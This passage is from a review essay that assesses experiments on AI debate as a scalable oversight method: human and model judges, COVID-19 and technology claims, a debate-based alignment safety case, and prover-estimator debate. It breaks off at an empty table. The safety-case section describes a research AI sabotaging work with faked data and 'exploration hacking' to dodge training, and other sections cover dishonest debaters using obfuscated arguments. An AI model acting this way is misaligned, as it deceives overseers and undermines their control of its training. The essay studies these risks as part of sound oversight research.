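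Irving and colleagues also proposed an experiment to measure how bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three, using a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased. Two later studies recruited judges who had opinions, but both fixed the length at three rounds, so they cannot show how bias changes with the length of a debate.

### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Michael, who had led New York University's 2023 study, was a co-author.

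The judges assessed 121 claims that other researchers had already checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge first called the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposing sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. The judge then answered again. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side.

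The models could cite web pages, including misinformation sites that supported the false side. GPT-4o had expanded the search results into longer passages for them to cite, and the judges could not open the sources. This protection is weaker than that in the 2018 proposal, which requires evidence that debaters cannot fake.

Each method produced 448 sessions. The percentages of correct answers were:

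| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for mainstream judges, who already trusted the science, and for sceptics. The improvements of 15.2% and 4.7% reported in the paper's abstract are the final gaps between debate and consultancy, not the gains from debate alone. The gaps differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The gap for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), nor was the test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs (p = 0.13).

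The published counts show that consultancy went wrong when the consultant defended the wrong answer. In those sessions, mainstream judges were right only 29% of the time, compared with 47% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident chatbot. Across both groups, dishonest consultants succeeded 63% of the time, whereas the human consultants of 2023 succeeded 40% of the time.

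Dividing people by their general views is a poor test of belief bias, because the sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else. Many of the claims, such as one about how flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses, had little to do with what divides the two groups.

Judges' confidence about the particular claim is more informative. Among judges who began with a wrong answer and a confidence of 40 or less, 61.5% switched to the right answer after a debate. Among those who began wrong with a confidence of 70 or more, only 33.3% did, even though one side was arguing for the truth. This roughly matches the concern raised in the 2018 paper, though the confident mistakes may have involved harder claims. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these confident mistakes, but the difference from debate was not significant.

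Debate made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true, where lower is better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so even the debate judges did only slightly better than that.

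The comparison between debate and consultancy has a more serious weakness, because the debate judges were a more careful group with more practice. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Similar accuracy before the sessions does not remove this problem, because it is weak evidence of how well someone weighs arguments. The seven-point improvement within debates is more reliable evidence than the ten-point lead over consultancy.

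The experiment with human judges also covered only one controversy, COVID-19, and only claims that scientific papers could settle. The team repeated it with claims about climate change, but used only model judges. Irving and colleagues had wondered whether debate could talk people out of mistaken moral views, which can't be checked against a set of known answers. Success with factual claims about masks is weak evidence that it can.

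### Ten scientific and technological developments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, on which people were likely to have an opinion but not a strong one. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten pairs on each of ten developments such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They also wrote one true and one false general statement about each development. The false one about supersonic aircraft was that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound.

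The researchers used the general statements to sort participants into "grounded" judges, who picked the true one, and "erroneous" judges, who picked the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. One pair was about whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Participants chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

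Five experiments with people produced 507 judgments. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Carro and colleagues pointed out that this prevents one debate from affecting how a person judges the next, as could have happened in the COVID-19 study, where debate judges averaged almost nine debates each.

Three of the experiments tested people judging alone. In the third, the final question was about a different specific statement on the same development, to see whether a corrected belief would carry over. The percentages of correct answers were:

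| Experiment | People | Before | After | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |

The group that read a debate and answered the same question improved by 16 points. It had started well below 50%, so guessing again would also have moved its score up towards 50%, but the pattern of changes is evidence against that explanation. After the debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong switched answers, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%, so the consultant changed many minds, but judges who had been right were about as likely to switch as those who had been wrong.

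The people in the two remaining experiments also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone, so including them gives a better estimate of the gain. Of all 324 people, 48% were right before the debate and 59% after it. Fifty-eight corrected a mistake and 25 abandoned a right answer, an imbalance that would be very unlikely by chance. Debate did move people towards the truth, but by about ten points rather than 16.

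The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The final accuracies in the table differ by nine points, a gap that groups this small could easily produce by chance (p ≈ 0.25). Comparing how much each group changed gives a p-value of about 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests.

In the first debate experiment, the accuracy of erroneous judges rose from 20% to 44%, and that of grounded judges from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant after correction, and the erroneous judges were still wrong more often than right. People who began less confident also seemed to gain about four points more, but this could have been chance. These judges' average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100, so many of them were correcting a guess rather than a firm belief.

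Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because accuracy was almost the same whichever question people answered at the end. The results are too uncertain to support this. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, and the improvement on related questions was not significant.

### What the ten topics have in common

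In all ten topics, the true general statement is that people have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false one is that they have not or are not. The specific statements follow the same pattern. A debater who argues that something exists can give names and dates, which the opponent then has to explain away. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an advantage for the truth from an advantage for whoever claims that a technology works. Including some topics in which the claimed achievement was false would have made this possible.

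Debaters also had to keep their arguments consistent with the general statement on their side, which probably made lying harder. The researchers intended this rule to stop both debaters from drifting towards the same position. In the debate about American policy, the honest debater describes the Concorde's commercial service, while the dishonest one has to maintain that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Without the rule, the dishonest debater could have accepted that the Concorde flew commercially and disputed only what the American government did.

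The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not ask experts to check them. On bioprinting, the statement marked true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge might dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested the first of the 2018 remedies by sorting their existing participants into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by each person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements were significant (p = 0.028).

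Much of this follows from arithmetic. If three judges decide independently and each has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

For p = 0.586, the share of individuals who were right after a debate, this gives 62.8%, almost exactly the groups' actual accuracy. But if p is 0.4, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting magnifies the judges' shared tendency, so it cannot correct a bias that most of them have. In groups where most members were erroneous judges, the majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% after it.

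Weighting by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did. This weighting also differs from the 2018 suggestion to find the better judges through independent tests or by comparing them with a more reliable signal. Confidence may be more useful for deciding when to trust a verdict. Among people who had read a debate on the question, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

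Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, two to four people talked online for up to ten minutes while a researcher kept the conversation going. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each judge joined a discussion with two language models that argued for opposite answers, but was not told that they were models. This was close to a second debate, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

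### Model judges with and without opinions

The same paper reports more than 40 experiments with language models as judges. When the researchers gave the models no belief to hold, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | 1.0 |
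| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.40 | 62.80 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.20 | 58.60 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.30 | 47.50 | below 0.01 |

Accuracy clearly rose only for GPT-5.2 and clearly fell only for Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4's six-point fall was not significant at the 5% level. Every model except Gemma finished at least as accurate as the people who had judged alone, although the paper's title contrasts people with "weaker AI models". The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate added little. Kenton and colleagues had found much the same on closed questions.

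The three small models favoured whichever argument came first, so their poor results are better evidence about these judges than about debate. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold either the true or the false general statement. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, but not significantly. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions told models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if given strong reasons. A model that keeps the assigned belief may just be giving more weight to the first instruction,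 which differs from a person's belief bias.

Increasing voting panels of such models from three judges to seven made no significant difference, and requiring three copies of Claude to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion among the judges improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed different models, from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so either the variety of models or the variety of backgrounds could be responsible.

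In panels of Claude copies, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The researchers thought this might challenge the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the difference was not significant after correction, and it arose when judges argued with one another, which is not the game the claim describes.

When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, it was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the human judges themselves. But with personas, its verdicts matched those of the corresponding people only 66% of the time, slightly less often than without them.

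The 78.5% accuracy comes from debates in which both debaters knew what the judge believed and could adapt their arguments to it. Accuracy was 77.3% when they did not know, so the knowledge did not visibly reduce accuracy. However, nobody had trained these debaters to win, and the 2018 warning was about debaters that learn through training which beliefs to exploit.

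## The studies set against the 2018 proposal, feature by feature

No experiment so far has reproduced the 2018 proposal in full. This does not by itself show that the experiments were unfair tests, because Irving and colleagues advised other researchers to test debate under conditions different from those they meant it for. But only some of the differences between the experiments and the proposal follow that advice.

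The table compares the main experiments with the proposal, which is in the first row. It omits small replications, benchmarks and Guan and Hou's study of the prover-estimator game, which has different rules. The last column lists known ties to Irving, Christiano or Amodei.

| Study | Answers | Debaters | Rounds, and who ends them | Judge | Debaters' advantage | Compared with | Result | Known ties |
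|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 proposal | Own choice | Self-play | Until a debater resigns, within a limit | Human, or a model of one | Capability | – | – | – |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round, 2022 | Assigned | People | 1, fixed | Human | More time with the story | Story and quotations; story alone | Arguments added nothing | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds, 2022 | Assigned | People | 2, fixed | Human | More time with the story | Story and quotations | Arguments added nothing | None |
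| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Assigned | People; prompted GPT-4 | Judge decides | Human | Hidden text | Consultancy | Better with people, no difference with GPT-4 | Irving and Christiano read a draft; one author also at Anthropic |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Assigned | Self-play | 1, fixed | Model trained on known answers | Hidden text | Judge without arguments | Better, but stronger debaters did not clearly help | Amodei's company; thanks Irving |
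| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Assigned | Prompted, best-of-N | 3, fixed | Human and model | Hidden text | Unaided judge; consultancy | Better than both | Anthropic authors and funding |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Assigned | Prompted, best-of-N | 3, fixed | Model | Hidden text; capability | Unaided judge; consultancy | Better than consultancy; little gain over unaided judge without hidden text | Irving's former employer and a co-author of his |
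| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Assigned | Self-play | 2, fixed | Model trained on human verdicts | Hidden text | Three forms of consultancy | Better, and training helped | Two authors from the 2023 NYU study |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Assigned | Prompted | 3, fixed | Human and model | Web sources | Judge before debate; consultancy | Better than both | One author from the 2023 NYU study |
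| Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026 | Own choice | Prompted | Debaters reply to each other | Model | Capability | Open consultancy; answers alone | Mostly worse | None known |
| Elasky and colleagues, May 2026 | Proposer picks answer, critic picks side | Prompted | One critique, or a longer exchange | Model | Capability | Open consultancy; answers alone | Better than consultancy in five of eight tests | None known; Kenton advised |
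| MATS researchers, 2026 | Proposer picks answer, critic must attack | Trained | One critique, or critique, reply and critique | Model | Capability | Training without a critic; training on known answers | Better answers than without a critic, in one run | None known |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Assigned | Prompted | 3, fixed | Human and model | General knowledge | Judge before debate; consultancy | People improved; most models did not | None known |
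| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Own choice | Prompted | 5, fixed | Model | Capability | Separate arguments; cooperative discussion | Worse than both on average | None known |

### Departures the 2018 paper allowed

Assigned sides and hidden texts cannot disqualify a test, because Irving and colleagues recommended both. They suggested a game in which debaters read a Wikipedia page and may show the judge one word of it. The hidden-text studies are versions of that game in which debaters may show more of the text. Anthropic's experiment differs most from it, since the debaters could quote as much as they liked, although the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

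Several experimenters had both debaters write at the same time, which also has support in the 2018 paper. Taking turns might favor whoever speaks first or last, and Irving and colleagues listed simultaneous statements among the remedies. They warned that this might make the game noisier or harder to learn.

It is less clear whether the judges' access to the story in the 2022 studies departed from the proposal. Irving and colleagues expected to learn a great deal from debates between people in areas where "experts have much more time than the judge", and the 2022 studies fit that description. But their advice on hidden information was also to limit how much the judge learns during the debate, and judges who could search the whole story had no such limit. This access therefore departed from the recommended design, though by less than critics of the null results might suppose.

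### Departures it did not allow

Most of the debaters in the table were never trained to win. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged, and described training the debaters as "the full setup required" for testing such methods. Michael and colleagues used practice and feedback instead, hoping to get as close as they could to how people would play at equilibrium. But nineteen people cannot search for unusual lies as thoroughly as an optimisation process can.

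In the 2018 proposal, a debate ends when a debater resigns, but none of the experiments used this rule. Michael and colleagues let the judge end the debate, and judges sometimes did so too soon. They credited this open-ended format with part of their success, but it broke one of the proposal's rules and probably reduced accuracy somewhat.

Training the judge raises a more serious problem. In the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues trained their judge in advance and then kept it fixed. They wrote that training judge and debaters together would be "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it assumes that someone already knows the truth, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. Anthropic trained its judge and debaters together in 2023, so the judge's rise in accuracy is better evidence for Anthropic's own agenda than for the 2018 proposal.

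Other studies gave judges less information about the correct answers. The judges in the single-turn study and in the 2023 human debates learned the right answer after each verdict. Khan and colleagues gave human judges no feedback after their initial training, to reduce learning effects. Arnesen and colleagues used a judge that comes close to the 2018 idea of a model that imitates a human judge.

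A less discussed omission concerns questions that cannot be settled. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is of this kind and successfully argues why, but a debater with an assigned side cannot do that. The two-turn study let the judge abstain, and the 2023 study let the judge state a probability, but neither response shows whether the question was unanswerable or the debaters just argued badly.

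### Which departures go with null results

Assigned sides do not explain the null results of 2022, because the clearest successes had them too. Debates have not done noticeably better when the debaters chose their answers. Elasky and Nakasako's results were mostly negative, and the debates run by Jiang and colleagues did worse than separate arguments. Those experiments also used weak model judges and no hidden text, so they don't show that letting debaters choose does harm, but they make it hard to argue that assigned sides were holding debate back.

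The lack of self-play doesn't explain the negative results any better, since Michael et al. and Khan et al. both got positive results without any training. Its absence matters more for how far to trust those positive results.

In 2022, the number of rounds seemed the most likely cause of the poor results, but later studies found that model judges gained little or nothing from extra rounds. Kenton and colleagues suggested that debaters may be able to settle QuALITY questions in their opening statements. If so, experiments on this dataset can't measure the value of rebuttals, however many rounds they allow. Whether extra rounds help human judges is still unknown, because nobody has randomly assigned people to judge shorter and longer debates on the same questions.

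Judges' access to the story fits the pattern of results much better. Judges could read the story in both studies with null results. When the story or article was hidden, judges usually did better with debate than with the alternatives, except for the weakest model judge and in debates argued by GPT-4. When the experimenters hid nothing and relied on a capability gap, the results ranged from harm to large gains.

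The comparison condition fits the pattern just as well, though. The 2022 studies required debate to improve on quotations alone, which is harder than improving on a consultant or on no help at all. Khan and colleagues also tried the harder comparison, using a model judge that could not see the story. The arguments again failed to help, even though hiding the text had made debate as a whole useful.

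This makes the change between 2022 and 2023 hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues' later results make it unlikely that open-ended length or questions from the judge explain it, but the hidden story and the new comparison were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated.

A fairly cheap experiment would help separate them. Researchers could show people only the quotations from the 2023 human debates, without letting them see the story.

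### How close each study came

The human debates run by Michael and colleagues and the human-judged debates run by Khan and colleagues come closest to testing the recommended design. In both, a person judged two opposing debaters who knew more than the judge and could show verified evidence. Kenton and colleagues came closer to the purpose of the proposal by testing a capability gap between debaters and judges, but they used no human judges or trained debaters.

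Two experiments stand out as tests of debate as a training method. Arnesen and colleagues used self-play and a judge modelled on people, but their debaters were weaker than the judge and had to defend assigned sides. The MATS researchers let the proposer choose its answer and then measured whether its answers improved, which is what the proposal is ultimately about. But their critic had to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

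The single-turn study of 2022 is the furthest from the original game, since neither writer answered the other. The May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues is also distant from it, because the critic gained nothing by beating the proposer. Its favourable results are therefore better evidence about the value of a second opinion than about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The 2018 paper focused most on trained debaters arguing before human judges. None of these experiments tested that setup, and nobody has yet published a result from it.

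### Ties to the three authors

Amodei now heads Anthropic. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the British government's AI Safety Institute. These moves connect several of the later studies to the three people who wrote the proposal, but none of the three is listed as an author of any of the eight papers and reports from 2022 to 2024 and May 2026 whose author lists appear here.

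Anthropic's 2023 update has the strongest link to the 2018 proposal. It came from Amodei's company, and Irving is one of 28 people it thanks for help, feedback and discussion. It does not describe his advice, so it is unclear whether he commented on training the judge alongside the debaters. Michael and colleagues thank Irving and Christiano for feedback on a draft of their paper. Comments on a draft can improve how researchers describe an experiment, but they usually come too late to change how it was run. Samuel Bowman, the paper's senior author, was by then at Anthropic as well as New York University.

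Khan and colleagues' paper has ten authors, four of whom listed Anthropic as an affiliation, and Anthropic provided some of the funding. Khan and colleagues thank Barnes for formative discussions but do not thank any of the three people who proposed debate in 2018. Kenton and colleagues do not thank those three either. However, Kenton's co-author Jonah Brown-Cohen had written a theoretical paper on debate with Irving, and another co-author, Rohin Shah, had commented on early versions of the idea in 2018.

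The two 2022 studies with null results had no visible connection to the three people who wrote the 2018 proposal. Everyone who wrote the studies worked at New York University or Stony Brook University, and the single-turn paper's acknowledgements list only funders. Christiano and Barnes discussed the first result publicly after it appeared.

A study's ties do not clearly explain whether it found a benefit. The least connected studies found none and better-connected ones did, but Bowman's group produced both kinds of result, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI's own team published unwelcome findings despite their close ties. Among the 2026 studies with no known tie, some found a benefit and others did not.

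The experimenters were less independent of one another. Bowman was an author of both 2022 papers, the 2023 human study and Khan and colleagues' paper. Julian Michael worked on the 2023 study, the self-play study and the COVID-19 study. Anthropic's update and Kenton and colleagues' paper both thank the same three people, each the lead author on another of the projects. People who share drafts, prompts and a favourite dataset are likely to share blind spots, so agreement among these studies is weaker confirmation than their number suggests.

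### Whether the paper was enough to work from

The 2018 paper gives the rules of the game and advice on testing it, which is enough to build an experiment. None of the experimenters reports needing private instructions from the originators, and they describe their designs by reference to the published paper. Michael and colleagues list the assigned sides, the judge's questions and the milder treatment of lies as their departures from it.

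The 2018 proposal gives much less help in deciding what counts as success. It sets no target for a judge's accuracy in debates conducted in ordinary language. OpenAI's physics team published a target of more than 90% in 2020, but most later experimenters asked only whether debate beat some alternative. The 84% and 88% accuracy that human judges reached in the two best-known successes would both have been failures by the physics team's standard. In a later forum comment, Irving wrote that a "high standard for efficacy" had distinguished Barnes's experiments from some of those that followed, and that he had recently been stressing this to another researcher, Jacob Pfau. He wanted Barnes and Pfau to discuss experimental design in detail before anyone ran more studies with people.

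## How the results were used by the proposal's authors and its critics

In 2025 Irving returned to debate as chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The experiments described so far play a surprisingly small role in what he and his colleagues wrote there. They kept working on debate despite the unfavourable results, though the favourable ones had not convinced them that it works. Their work changed most in response to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 finding about arguments whose flaw nobody can locate.

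### The 2025 safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman system to do AI research. The system works in an offline data centre for about twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. They were concerned about sabotage, such as faked data or a deliberately misleading experiment.

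The company trains this system through debate, and would have to defend four claims about it:

- Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy.
- At that equilibrium, the system answers wrongly in only a small share of cases.
- The share stays small while the system is in use, because the company continues the debate training throughout.
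- So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm, because effective sabotage would take more bad actions than the system could get away with between resets.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this kind of reasoning an "incentives" argument because it infers good behaviour from what training rewards.

Buhl and colleagues cite Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Arnesen and colleagues as evidence that debate improves accuracy when debaters have more information than the judge. They cite Kenton and colleagues and both 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues to show that this improvement has not carried over to settings where the difference in information is small or absent. This two-sentence summary is fair and gives the null results as much weight as the positive ones. It omits the other difference between the two groups,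 which is that Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations alone. UK AISI's forum version of the paper leaves out the related-work section, so people who read only that version don't see this summary.

Buhl and colleagues then use none of these experiments as evidence for any of the four claims. For the first claim, they want a proof that efficient debaters could reach the equilibrium, signs that further training no longer helps, and a guarantee against "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. They write that nobody knows how to get such a guarantee. For the second claim, they want another proof, along with evidence that human judges make few systematic errors. They suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, roughly what Michael and colleagues ran, but they describe these as evidence a developer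 might one day supply. They also warn that good judging in a subject like mathematics may not carry over to questions nobody can check.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish between scalable oversight as a training method that makes honesty a model's best policy and scalable oversight as a way of catching a model's errors while people are using it. The safety case for debate needs the training method. But most of the experiments measured a judge's accuracy with models that nobody had trained to debate, which is closer to catching errors.

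Buhl and colleagues still want to know, among other things, whether debate measurably improves performance, whether training reliably reaches equilibrium, and whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted. These are very basic questions to leave open after seven years of research. Buhl and colleagues note that most experiments have used QuALITY and simple debates that do not go deep into sub-arguments, and conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

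The research agenda that UK AISI's alignment team published the same month is blunter. The team wrote that, in theory, debate will not make models even approximately honest until someone solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also warned that tasks people can easily check may be unusually easy for oversight methods, and so hide the methods' failures. The team wanted debate to succeed, but its warning is a reason to distrust good results on short stories.

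### New rules for an old failure

In the original game, a debater who thinks an argument is wrong has to find the flaw. Debaters can exploit that rule by using obfuscated arguments, and Irving has since changed the rule twice with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind.

Their first attempt, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), dropped the assumption that the honest side has practically unlimited computing power, but it required a debater to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. This gave up the most attractive feature of the 2018 proposal, that a short exchange could settle a huge question.

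Prover-estimator debate, the game that Guan and Hou used, is meant to restore that feature. The prover, Alice, breaks her case into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not find a flaw. Alice then picks a claim to examine further and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right.

Suppose her argument has ten steps, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to challenge a step at random, and would miss the false one nine times out of ten. Now he can say that each step is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a step, says his estimate is too low, and a person then checks that step, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she earns

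0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

An argument that Alice cannot see through herself therefore brings her nothing.

The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. If her argument needs all ten steps, a dishonest Bob can reject the whole argument by casting a little doubt on each step, without being far wrong about any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If every claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a small number. In their example, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. In a proof that fails if any step fails, ρ is as large as the number of steps. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which makes it less useful but,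 in theory, no less safe.

Their theorem concerns average rewards, so it does not guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. It also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody would have. The limit on how much computation he needs includes the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of claims at each stage. With ten claims that factor is about a billion, so the theory works only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how that version defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and all three are listed as authors on the version dated July 2026.

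When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, Barnes replied that she was impressed by the mathematics but found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. She did not think the new rules solved her original examples, and said the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Pfau was less sure. He thought many people would learn something important from the proof that obfuscation makes the method less useful without making it unsafe. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way. She saw the difficulty as telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which a protocol that rejects both does not do.

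The new rules may also bring back the trick of giving "the iceberg" two meanings, which OpenAI's physics team had used cross-examination to stop. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so a prover could define a word differently in different parts of an argument. They hope a later protocol will combine the two.

### Whether the older experiments still count

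In almost all of the experiments, a judge read a transcript and picked an answer. Nobody estimated probabilities or followed a single claim down into its subclaims, so results from such debates, whether null or positive, are weak evidence about prover-estimator debate.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that experiments have shown "some positive signs", citing Michael, Khan and Kenton and their colleagues, but they leave out the null results of 2022. They also describe the experimental work as mostly debates with language models in every role, although Michael and colleagues used human judges throughout and people as most of the debaters. They cite Kenton and colleagues' study as a positive sign, while the safety case, which also has Irving as an author, cites it as a failure to generalise. The study contains both kinds of result, so neither citation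 is false, but someone who read only one of the two papers would get the wrong idea of the study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper is about theorems, and its proofs do not depend on the sentence about positive signs, which is background.

A person still makes the final decision in prover-estimator debate, so earlier evidence about how people judge remains relevant, including the COVID-19 study in which confident judges seldom gave up a wrong answer. When a reader commenting on the announcement asked what would happen if people were systematically biased, Irving replied that this could break the method regardless of which rules were chosen.

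Guan and Hou ran the only direct test, which failed, but their billion-parameter model was too small for the result to show much. In its agenda, UK AISI says it would like someone to try the protocol with people or current models.

### What Irving and Michael made of the evidence

Irving commented most directly on the later experiments in a 2025 exchange with Barnes. He said they had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, and that too little research had gone into the details as a result. He wanted more experiments with people, and new sets of questions designed to provoke such arguments. Barnes objected that if researchers only ask whether debate beats some alternative by a significant margin, they need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She preferred to test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply get the right answer very reliably.

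Pfau suggested a type of question that might work, in which the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and the judge, who cannot see it, decides whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof would naturally appear in a textbook. It is unclear whether anyone could support such a judgement with several independent pieces of evidence, which stability seems to require.

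Irving has since left AISI and is co-founder and chief scientist of a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that its founders believe "alignment is not on track". About two weeks later, Irving announced that the nonprofit would be renamed Resolution because another new company was already using the name Sequent. Its founding team also includes Pfau. Scalable oversight is one of the six areas it has begun working on, which also include learning theory and philosophy, so Irving is no longer relying on debate alone.

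Reed interviewed Irving on 29 June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He and Brown-Cohen had announced prover-estimator debate a year earlier, so he evidently does not regard it as the solution.

He also told Reed that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He said a superintelligent system would not have this weakness, so current experiments are "not in the right regime yet" and can teach only a limited amount about the future. This is a reason to give less weight to both failed and successful experiments.

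Of the other two people behind the proposal, Christiano has made no known public statement about the experiments since his comments in 2022. Irving told Reed that in about 2018 Amodei already believed that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable, a belief that would leave him with less need for debate.

Michael, who had worked on several of the experiments, assessed the results in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the autumn of 2024. He called the hidden-text results "lots of nice positive evidence", but only for some settings, and said that DeepMind's were a little disappointing. He thought models were not very good at debating or judging, and that debate might need as much human feedback and money as companies already spend on RLHF. He did not mention the two null results of 2022, though he had brought them up in the forum discussion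 a year earlier.

Michael also pointed out that experiments had made the supervisor more accurate but had not yet achieved the aim of making the trained model more accurate. The MATS researchers later reported an improvement in the trained model's accuracy, in a single run. Michael thought researchers had also neglected the case in which both debaters are wrong, and Elasky and Nakasako's judges later did badly in that case. He thought even complete success would not be enough, because a truthful model may still not know what its user really wants.

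### Who discounted which results

For almost every result, someone offered a reason not to take it at face value. If people had used those reasons only against results they disliked, the experiments could never have counted as evidence against debate. The table lists the main results that drew a published objection or qualification.

| Result | Direction | Who discounted it, and why | Has anyone used the same reason against results of the opposite kind? |
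|---|---|---|---|
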